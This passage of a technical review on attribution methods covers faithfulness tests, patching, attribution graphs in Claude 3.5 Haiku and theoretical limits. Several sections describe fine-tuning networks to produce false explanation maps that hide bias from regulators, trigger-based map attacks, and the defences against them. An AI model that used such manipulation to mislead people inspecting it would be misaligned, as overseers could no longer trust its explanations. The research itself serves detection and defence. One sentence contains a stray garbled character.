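| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Area under the curve | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.675 |

Both maps have an insertion score of 0.75, but $\rho$ is $0.225/0.75 = 0.3$ for the first and $0.675/0.75 = 0.9$ for the second. Most of the second map's score comes from a unit that was inactive in the clean run.

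For EQO, $\rho$ was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50, while for existing methods it was mostly between 0.36 and 0.46. Multiplying the averages suggests that EQO would still score roughly 0.58 and 0.70 on insertion without the supporting channels, which is more than any existing method scored with those channels included. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG16 changed almost nothing (the ratios were between 0.993 and 1.001), so the drop for existing methods depends on which channels are removed.

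A high insertion score alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. On bird photographs with VGG16, EQO's insertion score was 0.778, only slightly above the best existing method's 0.738. But in a test on 500 of these images, EQO's $\rho$ was 0.736, compared with 0.54 or less for the existing methods. EQO kept its advantage with a blurred copy of the image instead of a uniform colour.

### The gradient filter

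Zhang and McMillan reduce rerouting by filtering the gradients while they optimise the masks. Their strictest filter, value matching, blocks the loss gradient with respect to a neuron's activation whenever following it would move that activation further from its value in the clean run. If the activation was 2 in the clean run and is 3 on the altered image, the filter blocks a gradient that would raise it but lets through one that would lower it.

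The rule comes from adding a penalty to the loss for each neuron's distance from its clean value, weighted by $|\gamma|$. The combined gradient is

$$\gamma + |\gamma|\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde h - h),$$

which is $2\gamma$ when the loss pulls the neuron back towards $h$ and zero when it pushes the neuron away. Looser versions block only some of these pushes. One version stops only increases above the clean value, another stops only decreases below it, and a third stops only the switching on of neurons that were inactive in the clean run. The table gives the results for VGG16.

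| What the filter blocks | Insertion | Deletion | $\rho$ | Squared difference in activations | Black images giving the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 3.619 | 94.7% |
| Switching on inactive neurons | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.629 | 0.1% |
| Decreases below the clean value | 0.557 | 0.080 | 0.424 | 0.952 | 95.2% |
| Increases above the clean value | 0.489 | 0.130 | 0.365 | 0.567 | 0.1% |
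| Any move away from the clean value | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.545 | 0.1% |

Value matching lowers the insertion score by 0.217 on VGG16 and 0.259 on ResNet50. Blocking only the inactive neurons lowers it less, by 0.163 and 0.223 respectively. The filter improves the deletion score, even though the masks are optimised only for insertion. Filtering only the early layers kept the activations closer to their clean values than filtering only the later ones, probably because deviations in early layers spread to later ones.

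The close match in activations is weak evidence for the filter, because the filter was designed to produce it. The fall in $\rho$ is better evidence, because the optimisation never uses the supporting channels. But an ordinary $\rho$ does not rule out a failure. The version that blocks only decreases has a $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG16, yet it can still make a black image produce almost any class.

### How far the measures reach

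The size of $\rho$ depends on how one removes the channels. Across three layers of VGG16 and three stopping points, Grad-CAM's $\rho$ ranged from 0.246 to 0.607. EQO scored well above the other methods in all nine settings, so its lead is reliable across them, but no value of $\rho$ marks where a map becomes misleading. Setting channels to zero can also create internal states that never occur in normal use. Replacing channels with their average activation sometimes gave ratios above one. Zhang and McMillan didn't test activation patching, which would insert values recorded in another run.

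The ratio $\rho$ measures whether a score depends on the original channels, not whether the map ranks the right pixels first, so a map with a low $\rho$ can still be poor. Integrated gradients, for example, had a $\rho$ of 0.357 on VGG16 but a very low insertion score.

For the vision transformer DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan masked supporting image patches instead of channels. EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly below AttnLRP's 0.467, so this version of the test doesn't distinguish the two methods. The similar ratios don't show that AttnLRP reroutes the computation, because masking patches is closer to hiding parts of the picture than to switching off feature detectors. The other measures did distinguish EQO, which had the largest squared difference in activations and produced the requested class from a black image in 99.5% of cases.

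The study is therefore strong evidence that a high insertion score doesn't prove internal faithfulness, especially for methods that optimise the score directly. It isn't evidence that ordinary methods fail to the same degree. Even Extremal Perturbation, which also searches for masks but requires them to be smooth, had ratios of 0.368 and 0.408. All the experiments used image classifiers, and more realistic replacements for the missing pixels might allow less rerouting.

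### Networks trained to give a false map

In the converse case, the predictions stay nearly the same while someone changes the network to alter its explanations. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned trained image classifiers with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}.$$

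The second term penalises the difference between the network's heat map and a false one. In one version, the false map highlights the edge of the picture whatever the picture shows. The next table gives the results for Grad-CAM. Heo and colleagues chose the threshold for counting a map as fooled.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
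| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

In another version, they swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures containing both. The swap worked for about 95% of test images with LRP on VGG19. It never met their threshold on DenseNet121.

To check whether the altered networks had started using different pixels, they ran a deletion-style test on a DenseNet121 fine-tuned so that Grad-CAM would no longer highlight the most important pixels. Removing pixels in the order ranked by the original map affected the original and altered networks almost equally. Removing them in the order ranked by the new map had less effect than removing them in random order. The altered network evidently still depended on much the same pixels, and its new map ranked them incorrectly.

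The fooled Grad-CAM maps for ResNet50 may still describe one internal step correctly. Grad-CAM coincides with CAM on this network, so fine-tuning seems to have moved the evidence for the object to positions at the edge of the last feature maps. If so, the error comes from assuming that these positions represent the edge of the photograph.

Heo and colleagues describe a developer who hides a biased model from a regulator in this way. They argue that the regulator couldn't detect the bias without the original model or its training data. Their test suggests that the regulator could at least detect a bad map by comparing it with a random order on the submitted network, but this wouldn't reveal the bias, and a more careful manipulation might pass.

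The experiment shows that good accuracy and a plausible map are not enough to establish what a network uses. It doesn't show that ordinary networks have false maps, because the fine-tuning explicitly rewarded misleading explanations, which ordinary training doesn't do.

### Why the data don't fix the map

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why such manipulation is possible. Real inputs usually vary in far fewer ways than they have components. If they lie on a smooth surface of $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$, a classifier's outputs on real data determine its gradient only along that surface. The paper proves that, for any classifier with bounded derivatives, another exists that gives the same outputs on the whole surface but whose gradient map matches a chosen target with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$, after suitable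 rescaling. This bound holds because only the $d$ directions along the surface can contribute error, while the gradient in the other directions can be set freely.

Their loan example needs only three features: gender (1 for men, −1 for women), income, and tax, which is always 0.4 times income. The original model has weights (0.9, 0.1, 0), so gender dominates. The manipulated model adds

$$1000\,(0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}),$$

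which is zero for every real applicant, and its weights become (0.9, 400.1, −1000). For a man with an income of 1 in the model's units, gradient times input changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −400). Both sets of scores add up to 1, so completeness gives no warning.

The second map describes sensitivity accurately, because changing an applicant's tax without changing the income would alter the output enormously. But no real applicant has such a combination of tax and income, and decisions about real applicants still depend mainly on gender, so the map is misleading as an account of those decisions.

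Anders and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on three small image datasets until the attribution maps showed the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network produced misleading maps for the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

### Defences and detection

Anders and colleagues remedy this by keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the directions in which the data vary. In the loan example, this turns both models' gradients into about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), so gender ranks first again. For real images, one has to estimate these directions. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, and Anders and colleagues describe it as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

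Averaging gradients makes manipulation harder but not impossible. To get a convincing false SmoothGrad map from VGG19, Heo and colleagues had to give up around 10% of top-five accuracy. But adding noise to a manipulated network's weights didn't reveal the manipulation.

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, instead compute guaranteed bounds on each derivative. They let every weight vary by a set proportion and carry the resulting intervals through the forward and backward passes to get a range that must contain the derivative. For $f = 2x$ and a proportion of 10%, that range is 1.8 to 2.2. They also train networks to keep these ranges narrow, and theirs was the only training method that achieved certificates on all six datasets they tested, from financial tables to medical images. But a certificate covers only nearby weights and doesn't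 show that the starting map is right. It wouldn't cover the manipulated loan model, because a proportional change can't turn a tax weight of 0 into −1000.

Some attacks fine-tune a network to give a false map only when the image contains a trigger. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, found that such fine-tuning stores part of the change in the learned scales and shifts of batch normalisation. They discarded these values at test time and normalised each channel from the current images instead, which reduced the error in the maps by 91% without retraining. They tested this only on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Leaving batch normalisation out of the network from the start didn't prevent the attacks.

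Perturbation methods have a different weakness, which is that a model can detect the unrealistic inputs they create. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, in which a biased model applies a harmless rule to these inputs but still makes biased decisions about real applicants. Defences include drawing more realistic replacements and discarding altered inputs that look abnormal.

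Proving that an explanation was calculated correctly doesn't prove that it describes the model's computation. *ExpProof* (2025) uses cryptography to prove correct calculation without revealing the model, but acknowledges that the model may have been trained to give innocuous explanations. Ruling that out would require a proof of how the model was trained. Newer models are also vulnerable. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted manipulation of explanation maps for CLIP, which matches images with text, while its predictions stay the same.

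## Can the steps inside the network be attributed as well as the inputs?

An attention head, a layer or a single neuron can get an attribution score in much the same way as a word or a pixel. The score measures how much that part's activation mattered to the output. These scores may show what the network did with a word, which input attribution doesn't show. The methods are of the same three kinds as those for inputs.

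### Patching one activation at a time

Activation patching is the perturbation method. It needs two prompts, such as the sentence about John and Mary and a version in which the two people swap roles. One records the activations on both, then reruns the network on the first prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the second. If $n$ is the activation in the first run, $n'$ its value in the second, and $L$ the output measure (often a difference between two logits), the score is

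$$c = L(n \leftarrow n') - L(n).$$

If patching a head's output moves the answer from "Mary" towards "John", that output carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. The second run serves as the baseline, which is more realistic than setting the activation to zero. But combining one activation from the second run with many from the first may still produce a state that never occurs in normal use.

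Every part needs its own rerun. Scoring each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 144 reruns, and scoring each head separately at all 14 tokens takes 2,016. Attribution patching avoids these reruns by multiplying the recorded difference by a derivative:

$$\hat c = (n' - n)\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all the parts. Apart from the sign, each score is gradient times input with the second run as the baseline instead of zero.

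Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the recorded difference but replace the derivative with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

$$\hat c = (n' - n)\cdot \rho.$$

Relevance patching can attribute the steps inside the network, and it takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching. In experiments with relevance patching, the normalisation divisors and each activation function's ratio of output to input were frozen, but the attention weights were not.

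To see the effect of freezing the divisor, suppose a normalisation step divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its first entry becomes 0.6. The derivative of this result with respect to the first entry is 0.128, but with the divisor frozen at 5, the coefficient is 1/5, or 0.2. The table compares the true change in the result with the estimates from the derivative and the frozen coefficient for two patched vectors.

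| Patched vector | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | −1.20 | −0.77 | −1.20 |
| (6, 4) | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The first patch leaves the length at 5, so the frozen coefficient is exact. The second raises the length to about 7.2, and the derivative gives a closer estimate than the frozen coefficient. Freezing therefore helps when the two runs' vectors differ more in direction than in length, which is probably common when the prompts differ only in who gives and who receives.

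Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both approximations on 100 such prompt pairs in eight models. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching for three kinds of internal vector.

| Model | Residual stream, attribution | Residual stream, relevance | Attention output, attribution | Attention output, relevance | MLP output, attribution | MLP output, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
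| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
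| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching was useless, with a correlation of 0.006, while relevance patching reached 0.956. Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both methods did very well.

These results are strong for one narrow task, with prompts drawn from three sentence templates. Both methods did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so their accuracy may not carry over to larger networks. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates have the right scale, since doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged.

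### Dividing a probability among the layers

Patching scores don't generally add up to the output, but *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides a chosen token's final probability exactly among the layers. It uses the logit lens, which takes the hidden vector $h$ after each layer and applies the model's last normalisation, output matrix and softmax to it, skipping the remaining layers. Let $f(h)$ be the resulting probability of the chosen token.

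IG-Lens applies integrated gradients to $f$ along a straight line from each layer's vector to the next. By completeness, layer $\ell$ gets

$$\phi_\ell = f(h_\ell) - f(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Despite its name, IG-Lens is an activation-based method that subtracts successive logit-lens readings along a path. The path starts from a baseline, the average hidden vector over the positions in the text. The resulting shares add up to the final probability minus the baseline probability. Only the ends of each segment matter, so the default version computes no gradients.

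Nguyen applies it to Llama-3.2-1B's answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The layers up to the twelfth add 0.96 to the probability of "capital". The model splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi", and those same layers add only 0.03 to the probability of "anoi". Layers 14 and 15 add 0.18 and 0.19, and the last layer adds 0.59. Shares can also be negative, as when layer 14 lowers the probability of "capital" by 0.08 before layer 15 restores it.

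These numbers show when the output matrix could first decode the answer from the hidden vector, but not which layers the answer depends on. If an early layer supplied essential information in a form that the output matrix can't decode, and a later layer converted it, the later layer would be credited with the whole contribution. Nguyen acknowledges that the method leaves out effects that pass through later attention and MLP blocks, and proposes checking whether removing the layers with large shares lowers the probability most. That experiment would be a much better test than completeness, which the subtraction guarantees.

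### Building a graph of the intermediate steps

Scores for whole layers or heads are also hard to interpret, because a single layer or head often does several unrelated jobs. Researchers therefore train an additional network to express activations in terms of sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time. In another experiment by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, on matching verbs to their subjects in Pythia-70M, about 100 sparse features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 of the model's own neurons to account for half.

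Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, connected such features into attribution graphs in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP blocks. Its features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$, and each can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

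$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The training loss penalises active features and errors in $\hat y^\ell$, the copy of the MLP output. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

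Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest tokens. But small errors build up from layer to layer, and a model whose predictions differ from the original's half the time can't replace it by itself.

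Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add the recorded difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the clean run. This local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. These corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

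The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the added differences, which they call error nodes. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is now linear, so the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect of one unit of it on the target's input. This weight adds up all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, apart from constants. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trace stops there.

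Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To select the important ones, the method takes their absolute values, scales the edges into each node to sum to one, and adds up the products along all paths to the output. VTRACE uses the same matrix sum for paths between tokens, while here it is applied to features within one run. With the default settings, the method removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the influence on the output.

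Taking absolute values discards the sign of each edge. If a feature receives 5, 1 and −2, its input is 4, but the scaled edges are 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25, so the suppressing edge counts as a quarter of the influence. This is sensible for deciding which nodes to keep, but the path sums no longer show whether a node supported or opposed the answer.

### What a graph adds to a list of important words

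In the introductory example of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". An input attribution could correctly pick out "capital" and "Dallas". The paper's attribution graph also contains features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", and a more direct route that bypasses them. The researchers grouped related features by hand and chose names for the groups by looking at texts that activate the features.

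They then changed the features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features recorded from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an internal representation of the state affects the answer, which no score for the word "Dallas" could have shown.

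Another graph concerns a rhyming couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features at the line break affected the final word, but the same change at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model failed to plan in the other poems or the transcoder lacked the features needed to detect planning.

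For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The size stayed about right and the last digit was wrong, as the graph predicts, but the graph did not predict which wrong digit would appear. Suppressing the features for the 9 instead gave 91. Doubling the remaining digit would理explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

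These interventions are not fully independent tests of the graphs. With attention fixed, suppressing a feature will almost certainly affect the features it feeds directly, because the edge comes from the same weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only effects further along the chain really test the graph. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations to change the answer, and they usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the direction of the main steps than for their size.

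The published examples are also cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This is an informal judgement by the method's developers, but it is a reason not to assume that a typical prompt would produce a graph as clear as the one for Dallas.

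### Testing the graphs on the original model

The share of influence that starts at error nodes is one measure of what the graph leaves out. In an example graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the answer traces back to the input tokens and the rest starts at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traces back to the tokens. A request for malicious code with scrambled spelling and capitals was harder to trace. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

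Another gap is that the graphs contain only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the inactivity of the "can't answer" features is part of the explanation, but they don't appear in the graph unless the researcher adds them. The same problem arose in the small network $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, where the inputs raised the output by switching a unit off.

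A good graph should also predict the effect of removing a feature from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the relative change in the features downstream. The rank correlation between these changes and the influences in the graph was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect the frozen normalisation is the cause.

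In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar test on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four steps. Each graph explains the input to one feature at one step, rather than the whole image. For each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features, removed each from the original model at its own position, and measured the change in the input to each of the other 29. They then compared each graph's 870 measured effects with its predictions.

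| Graphs explaining | Median rank correlation | Share of the target's input from features | Share from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of the image | 0.69 | 46% | 30% |
| A feature of the prompt | 0.56 | 84% | 4% |

The shares are averages measured after pruning, and they exclude constants. The more complete graphs were worse at ranking the effects of removals. So a graph with few errors doesn't necessarily predict interventions well, just as completeness didn't guarantee good scores for inputs.

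Individual edges are less reliable than the correlations suggest, because pairs of features with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold in measured effect. The correlation for single graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The 86 targets came from the paper's own case studies. On two other image generators, the medians were 0.64 and 0.57.

Mazur and colleagues also asked whether a graph helps in choosing which features to change. Image generators tend to make a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Across eight prompts of this kind, FLUX.1[schnell] produced the requested colour in 36.2% of pictures, and suppressing one feature for red raised this to 56.2%. Suppressing three more features chosen from the graph raised it to 82.1%, compared with 76.7% for the three features most often active together with the red one, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.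 Suppressing the graph's features ruined the object less often, in 13.8% of pictures against 21.7%. The graph's advantage was larger in a related model, FLUX.1[dev], so the graphs seem to contain useful information beyond which features occur together.

### Why attention goes where it does

Like other methods that freeze attention, attribution graphs can show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer. The graph omits the obvious reason for choosing "Sally", which is that it followed "Aunt" earlier. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

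In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention scores, the numbers that a softmax converts into attention weights. A head computes the score between the position it attends from, $q$, and the position it attends to, $k$, as $x_q^\top W x_k$, where $W$ combines two of the head's weight matrices. If the two vectors are sums of features, $x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i$ and $x_k = \sum_j b_j u_j$, then

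$$x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, v_i^\top W u_j.$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. Biases and reconstruction errors add more terms, and all the terms sum to the exact score. A hundred active features at each position produce 10,000 pairs, so researchers look only at the largest terms.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name only in its effect on where these heads attended. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. This intervention directly tests the missing step, which an intervention with fixed attention can't do.

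In their most informative case, the researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow, with a yes or no answer. It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". Mostly the same kinds of features at "banana" fed the next step in both cases, so a graph without attention scores didn't explain the difference. Two different sets of attention heads carried the information. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention of one set and lowered that of the other, and "red" and "banana" did the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that the model first recalled the colour of bananas and then compared it with the question.

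The formula explains a position's score but not the resulting attention weight, which also depends on the scores of the other positions. With two positions, a score of 3 gives a weight of 0.88 if the other score is 1, but only 0.27 if the other is 4. A full explanation therefore has to cover the other positions too. Kamath and colleagues can compute their scores, but have no automatic way to find which of these positions matter.

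A single edge in the original graphs can also combine many routes through attention. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can cross each layer through one of the heads or along the residual stream. That gives $13^5$, or about 371,000, routes across five layers, without counting intermediate positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features after every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention block, so they can measure each head's contribution to it. But the edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear, which makes them more specific to the prompt.

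Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, object that single edges in an attribution graph are "modulated by dozens of attention components", so explanations take a lot of computation and are hard to follow. They change the model rather than the graph, by training it further with a penalty on attention links. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, while prediction loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo. The resulting circuits used up to four times fewer heads, and far fewer heads carried each edge in an attribution graph. This suits someone who can choose which model to use, but it doesn't explain the original model, since the retrained one may reach similar predictions in a different way.

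*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) extended the pairwise method from single prompts to one head's behavior across many texts. It examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for individual examples suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The attributions were reasonable for the individual examples but didn't reveal this cutoff.

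Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. The pairwise scores linked this attention to a feature for Zambia at "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. The word "a" would have been the wrong label for this link, which Luger and colleagues could explain only after tracing what the vector at that position contained.

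## Are there limits that no attribution method can escape?

Better approximations and more realistic baselines could remove some errors in today's attribution methods. Four mathematical arguments point to limits that would remain even if a method computed its scores exactly, but each rests on premises that one can question.

### One number per input

When the inputs are 0 or 1, the function $x_1x_2$ is 1 only if both inputs are 1, while $\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$, a shorter form of the saturated network from earlier, is 1 if at least one input is 1. Yet at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5) for both functions.

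For both functions, the slope with respect to each input averages one half along the path. The inputs can be added in two orders, and each input accounts for the whole change in output in one of them.

Suppose one bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant has both a salary and a guarantor, and another bank's model requires only one of the two. The attribution scores for an applicant who has both are the same for the two models, but if the guarantor withdraws, only the second bank still approves the loan. The applicant can't tell from the scores alone which model requires both.

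Changing the method only changes which functions receive the same scores. Occlusion separates the product from the minimum, giving (1, 1) for the product and (0, 0) for the minimum. But it also gives (1, 1) for $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, in which the inputs don't interact. With $d$ inputs that are each present or absent, a function has $2^d$ outputs. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each function. Such a method reduces the $2^d$ outputs to $d$ numbers, so it must give identical scores to many different functions.

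The natural reply is to score pairs of inputs as well. The interaction that explained the gap between occlusion and Shapley values distinguishes the two functions, since it is 1 for the product and −1 for the minimum. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) extends integrated gradients to pairs with Integrated Hessians, which treats one input's score as a function of all the inputs and applies integrated gradients to it. For the product, the score of $x_1$ is $x_1x_2/2$, and the second application divides its value of 0.5 into 0.25 for $x_1$ itself and 0.25 for its interaction with $x_2$. For the minimum, the same 0.5 divides into about 0.67 for $x_1$ itself and −0.17 for the interaction.

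Scoring pairs of tokens requires many scores. A 14-token sentence has 91 pairs, and a 1,000-token prompt has 499,500. Pairs also don't capture effects that need three or more inputs. Scoring every possible group of tokens would capture them, but 14 tokens would then need 16,383 scores, which is as long as a table of the network's outputs for every combination of tokens.

Scoring a few well-chosen groups of features is a compromise. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per feature fails even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed. For the product, the pair could get 1 and each input alone 0. For the minimum, each input alone would get 1 and the pair −1. Group scores are an improvement when few groups are important, but a person or a method has to find those groups.

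So the argument is a sound objection to inferring a mechanism from a list of scores, but not to the scores themselves. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, saying that they did not address the interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

### The same function by different steps

Even a complete list of interactions describes only the function. This leads to a conflict between two demands that both sound reasonable:

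1. Networks that give the same output for every input should get the same scores. This is implementation invariance.
2. Networks that use their inputs in different internal steps should get different scores. This is what internal faithfulness seems to require.
3. Some networks compute the same function by different steps.

No method can meet the first two demands for the networks described in the third. A small example is the pair of networks $y = x_1 + x_2$ and $y = (2x_1 + x_2) - x_1$, both evaluated at (1, 1). In the second network, $x_1$ reaches the output by two routes, which contribute 2 and −1.

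| Network | Routes from $x_1$ | Routes from $x_2$ | Signed sums | Shares of the absolute contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 50% and 50% |
| $(2x_1 + x_2) - x_1$ | 2 and −1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 75% and 25% |

The signed sums satisfy implementation invariance but don't show the cancellation. The absolute shares are affected by the cancellation, but it can't be identified from them, because $3x_1 + x_2$ would also give 75% and 25%. A score can therefore depend on a network's internal steps even when those steps can't be worked out from the score.

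Defenders of implementation invariance regard such differences as noise. Sundararajan and colleagues note that attribution is defined as assigning credit for the output to the inputs, with no mention of how the network is built. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that without this invariance, scores might carry information about the architecture, and *Explaining Explanations* calls such aspects of a model's structure unimportant.

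Whether the internal differences between the two networks matter depends on what one plans to do. Setting the unit that holds $2x_1 + x_2$ to zero changes the second network's output from 2 to −1, but the first network has no such unit. Anyone who wants to edit or monitor the network's internals needs to know about this difference, while someone who can only change the inputs will never observe it.

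Sundararajan and colleagues' own counterexample to DeepLIFT can be read both ways. It consists of two networks,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

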